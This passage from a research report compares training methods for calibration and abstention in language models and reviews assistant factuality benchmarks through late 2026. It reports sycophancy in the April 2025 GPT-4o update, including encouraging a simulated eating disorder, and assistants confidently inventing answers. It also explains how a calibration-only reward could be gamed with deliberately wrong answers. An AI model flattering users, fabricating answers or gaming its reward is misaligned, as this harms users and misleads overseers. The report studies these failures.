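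Confidence means how strongly the model favours a few candidates for the next token. Li and colleagues checked whether the model's confidence before it began reasoning was higher on problems it could solve. They also measured confidence after reasoning, and compared a majority vote over many solutions with a vote among only the most confident tenth of those solutions.

| | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, majority vote | Accuracy, most confident tenth |
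|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.59 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| SFT | 0.53 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.32 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.64 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

An AUROC of 0.32 is worse than chance, which means the reinforcement learning model tended to be more confident in its first token on problems it went on to fail. Reversing the order of its scores would give an AUROC of 0.68, higher than any other version's, but a developer would have to know in advance to reverse them. The measure also uses only the first token of the reply, and high confidence in that token does not necessarily mean high confidence in the whole solution.

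The same model's confidence was the most useful of the four for choosing among completed solutions. More than half of the average gain came from one competition, AIME 2025, where accuracy rose from 29.3% to 40.7%. The SFT model's confidence worked best for stopping unpromising attempts during reasoning. On AIME 2024, this raised the SFT model's accuracy from 18.8% to 26.9% with only 30% of the tokens.

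These results are compatible with those of Xie and colleagues. Li and colleagues tested how confidence ranks problems and solutions, and their measure isn't on a 0 to 100% scale, so it can't be used to calculate ECE. A model can be badly overconfident and still rank its finished answers well, so reinforcement learning does not simply destroy information about which answers are right.

### Rewards for correct answers only

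Reinforcement learning with checked answers can show whether models become overconfident without training on human preferences. The best evidence comes from studies of better rewards, which also train a comparison model rewarded only for correctness. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model either on mathematics or on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) used mathematics problems and two models from the company Cohere. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) also used mathematics. In *Scaling with Confidence*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used mathematics, science and logic.

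All four measured the models' stated confidence. The table gives expected calibration error (ECE) in percentage points before and after training that rewarded only correctness, on questions like those in training and on other benchmarks.

| | Model | Similar questions | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | Qwen2.5 7B | 53 → 37 | 40 → 46 |
| Damani and colleagues, mathematics | Qwen2.5 7B | 39 → 26 | 45 → 49 |
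| Finlay and colleagues | Cohere 7B | 21 → 21 | 47 → 57 |
| Finlay and colleagues | Cohere 30B | 14 → 16 | 48 → 59 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | 34 → 32 | 47 → 52 |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 45 → 29 | 28 → 31 |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | 13 → 46 | 35 → 34 |

On questions similar to the training questions, calibration error fell in four of the seven runs, but this does not show that the models became better at judging their own answers. In the HotpotQA run, accuracy rose from 40% to 63%. The final calibration error (ECE) was 37 points, which at 63% accuracy means that the model stated almost 100% confidence in nearly every answer. Its AUROC was exactly 0.50, so its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Calibration error fell because more of the answers were right. On other benchmarks, accuracy barely changed, and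 calibration got worse in six of the seven runs, including the HotpotQA run.

Damani and colleagues started from a base model and used no human comparisons, so overconfidence can arise without human feedback. Neither they nor Finlay and colleagues penalized drift from the starting model, and pipelines that keep this penalty may produce a weaker effect.

#### Factual accuracy in reasoning models

Developers mainly use correctness-only rewards to build reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Whether this training harms factual accuracy is disputed. DeepSeek reported that its reasoning model R1 did better on SimpleQA than its predecessor, while OpenAI found more hallucination in o3 than in the earlier o1. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for an explanation in how developers trained such models,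 comparing twelve reasoning models with related non-reasoning ones. The table gives the range of changes in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Training of the reasoning model | Number of models | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 4 | +0.6 to +4.7 | +2.2 to +4.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 3 | −3.8 to +0.6 | −29.9 to −5.6 |
| SFT only, on another model's reasoning | 5 | −5.0 to +0.1 | −16.0 to +1.7 |

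The pattern is clear, but training may not be the only cause. The models came from different developers, who used different data. The Qwen3-32B comparison, one of the four in the top row, compares one model with its reasoning on and off, so it measures the benefit of reasoning before answering rather than the effect of a training stage. DeepSeek-R1 is compared with DeepSeek-V3, a finished assistant, because the base model was too expensive to run.

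The largest loss also seems to have a cause other than forgotten facts. MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, a model trained with reinforcement learning alone, scored 15.5% on TriviaQA, compared with 45.4% for its base model. Yao and colleagues found that models trained this way often repeated the same flawed line of thought or gave a final answer that did not match their reasoning. A short SFT stage before reinforcement learning may prevent these failures by teaching the model how to reason and then conclude. Yao and colleagues also found that the output probabilities of models trained with SFT alone or reinforcement learning alone were poorly calibrated. The scores in the table count only right answers, so they do not distinguish false answers from abstentions.

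#### Loss of refusals

A reward based only on correctness gives no credit for "I don't know". *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) reports that models became less likely to refuse unanswerable questions after reinforcement learning, and attributes this to rewards that do not discourage overconfident answers. Adding artificial, unanswerable math problems to the training data reduced this effect. Kirichenko and colleagues (discussed by Damani and colleagues) also found that training for reasoning often made models worse at abstaining.

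A developer can use reinforcement learning without producing a model that answers everything. In Becker and colleagues' tests of Olmo 3 Instruct, refusals rose slightly after reinforcement learning with checked answers. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini also abstains much more often than the older o4-mini. Neither case shows which part of the training was responsible.

### Rewards for factual answers

Developers can also keep preference training but change what counts as the better answer. In an early example, *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), Tian and colleagues used DPO to make a model's statements more accurate. Lin, Gao and colleagues reported in *FLAME* (2024) that this kind of training improved factuality but made models worse at following instructions.

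Lin and colleagues explain that helpfulness and factuality conflict because preferences for helpfulness encourage long, detailed answers, which contain more claims that could be false, while the easiest way to avoid false claims is to say less. When they used both kinds of preference in the same DPO run, the model became more helpful and more factual than its SFT version. But rewarding a model for making fewer false claims does not train it to indicate its confidence in the claims that remain.

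### RLCR: rewarding correctness and calibration together

Damani and colleagues do reward this. In their method, called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model reasons, gives an answer, analyses its own uncertainty, and states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $z = 1$ for a right answer and $z = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

The second term is the Brier score. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the average reward works out as

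$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q - p)^2$$

For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the true probability $p$ that the answer is right. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's true probability as its confidence.

Suppose the model's best guess has a 60% chance of being right. The table compares three strategies under three rewards.

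| Strategy | Correctness only | Calibration only | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess, 90% confidence | 0.60 | −0.33 | 0.27 |
| Best guess, 60% confidence | 0.60 | −0.24 | **0.36** |
| Deliberately wrong answer, 0% confidence | 0 | **0** | 0 |

RLCR rewards both correctness and calibration, which avoids the problems of rewarding either one alone. A model rewarded only for correctness has no reason to report 60% confidence rather than 90%. If the reward covers only calibration, the model's best strategy is to give a deliberately wrong answer, because it can then predict its failure perfectly.

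The choice of the Brier score matters because its penalty can never exceed 1. If the penalty were the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, as in pretraining, it could grow without limit. The honest best guess would then earn 0.60 − 0.67, or about −0.07, and the deliberately wrong answer would again do better. Damani and colleagues prove that other suitable scoring rules also work if they are bounded.

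Rewarding calibration alone can reduce accuracy. When Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B this way, its average accuracy fell from 43.9% to 23.3%, though its ECE of 8 points was the lowest of the methods they tried. RLCR reached 46.7% accuracy with an ECE of 11 points. For the larger Qwen2.5-VL 7B, calibration-only training did not reduce accuracy, but it missed most of the improvement that a correctness reward would have brought.

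In the main experiment, Damani and colleagues removed some of the paragraphs needed to answer the HotpotQA questions, so the model often had incomplete evidence. ECE was 3 points with RLCR and 37 with correctness-only training, while accuracy was 62.1% and 63.0%, respectively. On six other benchmarks, RLCR's ECE was 21 points instead of 46. AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.69 on HotpotQA and to 0.68 elsewhere, so RLCR did more than lower every confidence score.

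RLCR changes both the reward and the prompt, which asks the model to analyse its uncertainty. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. Giving the correctness-only model the same prompt reduced its ECE only from 37 to 34 points, while the RLCR model's ECE was still only 9 points when it had to skip the analysis. Both runs used the same algorithm, starting model and questions, so the comparison is the strongest evidence that reinforcement learning does not inevitably cause overconfidence.

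The result concerns the model's stated confidence, which did not become fully consistent. When the model gave several incompatible answers to a question from an unfamiliar benchmark, its confidence levels often added up to more than 100%. RLCR also does not teach the model to abstain, because even a very unlikely guess earns slightly more reward on average than a certain failure. The model therefore still answers, and it is up to the user or developer to ignore answers with low confidence.

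### CALIBER: confidence before and after reasoning

Finlay and colleagues argue that a single confidence estimate is not enough for a reasoning model. Before reasoning, the model can only estimate how likely it is to solve the problem. Afterwards, it can estimate whether its particular answer is correct. CALIBER trains the model to give both estimates, with a different target for each. If the model solves a problem in six of eight attempts, the target for confidence before reasoning is 75% in every attempt. The target for confidence after reasoning is 100% in the six successful attempts and 0% in the other two.

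On mathematics problems like those in training, the 7B model's expected calibration error was 2.8 points with CALIBER, compared with 9.2 with RLCR and 21.1 with correctness-only training. For the 30B model, RLCR was already well calibrated at 2.9 points, and CALIBER reached 2.2. Finlay and colleagues chose which version of each model to report by its calibration on the same test questions, so these figures probably understate the error somewhat for all the methods.

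The results on other benchmarks do not have this problem. On TriviaQA, the 7B model's ECE was 8 points with CALIBER and 16 with RLCR. On SimpleQA, where the model was right only 5% of the time, the figures were 30 and 55. When Finlay and colleagues swapped the two targets, the 7B model's calibration on mathematics changed little, but its ECE on SimpleQA rose from 30 to 53 points. Matching each estimate to its target therefore seems to matter most on unfamiliar questions.

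A model can have a low ECE without being able to tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones. In one of the competing methods, the model stated its confidence only before reasoning. On mathematics, the 30B model achieved an ECE of 2.3 points but an AUROC of 0.51, which is close to chance, because it had learned to state roughly its average accuracy every time.

### CalibSFT: preparing the model for calibration rewards

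Wang and colleagues identified a different weakness in these rewards. Reinforcement learning can only reward what the model actually does, and the three models they examined, including Olmo 3 7B, stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than one reply in twenty. If $\pi_i$ is the probability that the model states confidence value $i$, $u_i$ is the average reward for that value and $J$ is the average over all values, the training signal for value $i$ is

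$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

Suppose a reply that states 30% confidence on a hard question would earn a reward 0.4 above average. If the model states 30% in one reply out of ten, the average signal is 0.04 per reply. If it does so in one out of a thousand, the signal is 0.0004, and the model hardly learns from it.

When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise, because the model moved between a few high confidence values without learning to separate right answers from wrong ones. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

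Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of SFT before reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times, and every answer receives a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own score (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the target is 80% for the right ones and 30% for the wrong ones, so the average target equals the 60% success rate. The researchers then select equal numbers of examples for each target value, to train the model to state low confidence as well as high. The model learns to state confidence from all the examples, but learns reasoning only from the correct ones.

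With this preparation, RLCR's ECE fell from 14.5 to 8.6 points on mathematics and from 31.2 to 18.2 on general benchmarks, while accuracy rose by almost two points on both. The preparation also improved calibration with four other reinforcement learning methods. CalibSFT alone reduced ECE on general benchmarks from 46.9 to 25.5 points, but AUROC fell from 65.7% to 61.2%, so confidence became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. The model needed reinforcement learning to learn that distinction in a way that carried over to new subjects.

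Damani and colleagues had tried a simpler SFT stage before RLCR, using 500 solutions from the base model with analyses of uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1. This stage also improved calibration, but accuracy on other benchmarks was 43.8%, seven points lower than with RLCR alone. CalibSFT uses only the model's own text, which may be why it avoided such a loss, though the starting models and the amount of data also differed.

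### What calibration rewards cost in accuracy

The next table shows what changed when researchers replaced a correctness-only reward with each of these methods. The first figure in each pair is for the correctness-only model, and ECE is in percentage points.

| Method | Accuracy, similar questions | ECE, similar questions | Accuracy, other benchmarks | ECE, other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
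| RLCR, HotpotQA | 63.0% → 62.1% | 37 → 3 | 53.9% → 56.2% | 46 → 21 |
| RLCR, mathematics | 72.9% → 72.7% | 26 → 10 | 52.5% → 50.9% | 49 → 25 |
| CALIBER, 7B | 78.9% → 78.0% | 21 → 3 | 36.0% → 35.4% | 57 → 16 |
| CALIBER, 30B | 83.3% → 81.7% | 16 → 2 | 40.8% → 40.0% | 59 → 18 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 64.2% → 67.2% | 32 → 9 | 43.9% → 45.7% | 52 → 18 |

The largest loss of accuracy was 1.6 points. Accuracy rose with CalibSFT, though the method required generating 50 answers to every training question. Calibration improved much more, but calibration error on unfamiliar benchmarks was still between 16 and 25 points. All these methods also need training questions whose answers a program or another model can check. A biography or medical advice contains many claims of varying certainty, and a reader could not tell from a single confidence score for the whole reply which claims to doubt.

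## Observations of deployed assistants

Outsiders can neither vary nor fully inspect the training of the assistants most people use. Evidence about these assistants comes from developers' explanations of changes in behaviour, and from tests of how often a finished assistant answers correctly, answers wrongly or declines to answer.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article about the episode, describes how ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger for a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for them.

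OpenAI explained the failure twice. The first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), described the training in more detail. OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines reward signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour), and whether users like it.

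The April update combined several changes, including fresher data and new ways of using feedback and memory. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers. Memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

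The exact solution of the RLHF objective shows how a change in weights could have such a large effect. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply one point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal does the reverse. Raising the thumbs signal's share of the weight from 40% to 60% changes a 0.2-point lead for the candid reply into a 0.2-point lead for the flattering one. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a starting model that gives both replies equally often, the share of flattering replies rises from 12% to 88%. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI gave no weights in either account.

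OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. The standard evaluations looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. The company judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to the reward, so a model trained to please users would tend to pass. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive response from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

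OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early use had led it to change the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. This change reduced much of the harm. On Monday, OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a release, even if A/B tests looked good. Until then, it had used its hallucination tests mostly to track progress. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the release process, planned an optional early testing phase, and promised to announce even subtle updates. In the first account, it had said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

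The sycophancy appeared with the update and OpenAI removed it by restoring the old version, so there is little doubt that the update caused it. The role of the thumbs signal is less certain, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report a version of the update trained without that signal. MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* named a change in the system prompt as a possible cause, because outside observers had found that change but could not see the reward. The episode fits the evidence that raters slightly favour agreement, but neither account gives accuracy figures, so it is unclear how much factual reliability suffered.

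### Guessing and abstaining on SimpleQA

An assistant can also mislead users by answering when it has no good answer. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek replied "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none said it didn't know or asked for context.

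Assistants differ greatly in how often they guess, as the SimpleQA results of OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-mini show. Kalai and colleagues published one set of figures in a 2025 post on OpenAI's website and later ran the test again. In a further run, they told the models that only right answers would earn credit and that they should always make their best guess.

| | Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
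|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 figures | GPT-5-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| Later run | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| Later run, told to guess | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When told to guess, GPT-5-mini did slightly better than o4-mini, so its lower accuracy without that instruction came from its tendency to abstain, not from having less knowledge.

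GPT-5-mini had also tended to abstain on questions it would have got wrong. In the later run, 43% of the answers it gave without the instruction were right. The instruction led it to answer an additional 62% or so of the questions, but overall accuracy rose by only six percentage points, so roughly one in ten of the extra answers was right. The model therefore had useful information about which questions it could answer, but one sentence in the prompt was enough to stop it from using that information. InstructGPT's readiness to answer also depended on the prompt, but the instruction made it more cautious.

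### Telling models what an error costs

Kalai and colleagues then tested four larger reasoning models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions in February 2026. They first asked the questions with no mention of scoring, and then repeated the test with a scoring rule added to each question, using error penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points. The prompt stated each penalty as the equivalent credit for abstaining, such as 75% for a penalty of 3.

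The first three columns of figures below show the results without a scoring rule. The rates for wrong and declined answers are calculated from the published scores. The last two columns show the score per 100 questions with a one-point penalty for each error, one for prompts that stated the rule and one for prompts that didn't.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score, rule not stated | Score, rule stated |
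|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 43 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 5 | 18 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 2 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 7 | 14 |

Stating the rule helped all four models, and they abstained more often as the penalty rose, but still not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, every model scored below the zero that a program would get by answering "I don't know" to every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, even though the rule made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence. At a penalty of 9, fewer than 90% were right.

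Kalai and colleagues take this as a sign of strong overconfidence. A model may also have estimated its chances reasonably but failed to apply the rule properly. The test did not require models to state their confidence, so the scores alone can't show which explanation is correct.

The same experiment shows that these assistants had more information about their own uncertainty than a single reply revealed. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer a question twice and then judge whether its two answers agreed. The model gave its first answer if they agreed and abstained if they didn't, which is a crude form of sampled confidence. With no scoring rule in the prompt, this method cut wrong answers from 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro, from 44% to 14% for GPT-5, from 47% to 15% for Grok 4, and from 30% to 20% for Claude Opus 4.5, which already declined a third of the questions.

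Accuracy also fell, by 3 points for Claude up to 13 for Grok, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. It helped a little even with no penalty, because the model then used its second attempt to choose the better answer instead of abstaining.

These error rates come from deliberately hard questions. Monperrus (2026) asked 29 models about his own biography and found that several, including the GPT-5 family and Claude Sonnet 4.5, made no false statements. This test is far too narrow to give a general error rate, but it shows how much such rates depend on the questions.

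### Accuracy and error rates in late 2026

For newer models, the most useful public figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall run by the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Its questions cover business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. A right answer adds one point, a wrong answer subtracts one, and declining to answer leaves the score unchanged. The net score runs from −100 to 100.

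Scores have risen quickly. When the test launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best models scored only slightly above zero. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* rankings from spring 2026 with 33. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 44. In October, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* rankings for this harder version in early December with 67.

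The net score and the accuracy together give the share of wrong answers, which the table shows for four models. The last column shows what Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate. Of the questions a model did not get right, this is the share it answered wrongly rather than declining or answering in part.

| | Version of the test | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | "Hallucination rate" |
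|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 65% | 22% | 13% | 64% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

Claude Fable 5.2 gave wrong answers to 12% of all questions and to 57% of the questions it did not get right. The 57% figure describes what the model tends to do when it lacks the answer, while the 12% figure is closer to how often users see a wrong answer, at least on questions of this difficulty.

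A model can gain accuracy by answering more often. Artificial Analysis (2026) noted in September that Fable 5.1 got 1.8% more of the questions right than Fable 5 but also got about 1.8% more wrong, so the two had the same net score. *The Decoder* reported a similar change in Claude Opus 5, which answers more often when unsure, and its article *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* gives the model's hallucination rate as 50%. Fable 5.2, by contrast, had much higher accuracy and fewer errors on a harder set of questions.

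Google's newest models abstain far more often. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rate in Artificial Analysis' December rankings, at 4%. They therefore answered at most about 4% of all questions incorrectly, a third of Fable 5.2's share. But they must also have answered fewer correctly, because versions of Fable 5.2 hold the three best net scores, the lowest of which is 64. A model with a 4% hallucination rate and a net score of 64 or less can have answered at most about 66% of questions correctly.

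Which behaviour is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy reached that upper limit of 66%, it would overtake Fable 5.2 once the penalty exceeded about 1.2 points. If its accuracy were lower, the penalty would have to be larger.

A low hallucination rate does not by itself make an assistant useful. LFM3-1.7B comes next after the two Geminis, at 8%, and MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate of all in September, at 1%. Both are tiny models that can store few facts.

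### Why outsiders cannot credit a stage

Within a year, Google's models went from almost always guessing to usually abstaining when they lacked an answer. Gemini 3 Pro declined only 1% of the SimpleQA questions. Anthropic's lead on AA-Omniscience in November 2025 came from a low hallucination rate, but when Claude Fable 5 took first place the following June, Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed its score to accuracy. Changes this large within one company suggest that abstention depends heavily on developers' choices, but they do not show whether those choices concerned the pretraining data, the SFT examples, the reward or the instructions given to the finished model. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* reports that Google did not disclose Gemini 3 Pro's training methods.

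OpenAI's Model Spec states that indicating uncertainty or asking for clarification is better than giving confident information that may be wrong, as Kalai and colleagues note. *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarizes the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which is Anthropic's report on the model's tests and risks. According to the summary, Anthropic made honesty and fewer hallucinations core training objectives for the model. Anthropic's idea of honesty includes expressing appropriate uncertainty and not guessing when confidence is low. The company found that the model did better than any earlier Claude on nearly every measure of honesty it used.

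The aim of a training stage is weak evidence of what the stage achieved. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5, a later Anthropic model, ranked first for accuracy on AA-Omniscience but only 15th for avoiding wrong answers when it could have declined to answer. To link an aim to a result, outsiders would need to know how Anthropic rewarded honesty and how the same model behaved without that reward.

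Developers' own test results can also be hard to interpret. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it reported a hallucination rate of 4.2%. OpenAI changed the figure to 2% later that day and back to 4.2% by the next evening, according to Forlini (2026), *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*. The figure for the older GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model, the software around it and the particular run. Astra's rate was lower than Sol's in every version of the announcement, but how much lower is uncertain. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that the system card did not even give the number of test questions.

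Even an independent test may measure more than one model. Claude Fable 5 passes some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, as a safeguard. Artificial Analysis found that this happened on 9% of AA-Omniscience questions, so its published score mixes the two models' answers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that another tester, Vals AI, published one set of scores that included the older model's answers and another that counted each refusal as a failure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model with different safeguards, so two assistants with the same training can behave differently on sensitive subjects.

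### Answers with web search

Access to a search engine can change accuracy without any change to the model. Google's FACTS benchmark has separate parts for questions that a model must answer from memory and questions for which it can search the web. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives these scores:

| | From memory | With web search |
|---|---|---|
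| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% |

When these models answer from memory, the best and worst are 46 points apart, but with search the gap is 11 points. An assistant that can look things up depends much less on what its base model learned in pretraining. However, the two parts use different questions, so the difference between the columns doesn't directly measure what search adds. Claude's low score from memory may also be partly due to abstention, since Claude Opus 4.5 declined to answer a third of the SimpleQA questions in Kalai and colleagues' test.

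Finding the right document does not guarantee a faithful answer. Another part of FACTS supplies a text with each question, and the model must base its answer on that text. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 scored between 69% and 70% on this part, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62%. Staying within a supplied text was harder than answering the search questions, at least for the first two models.
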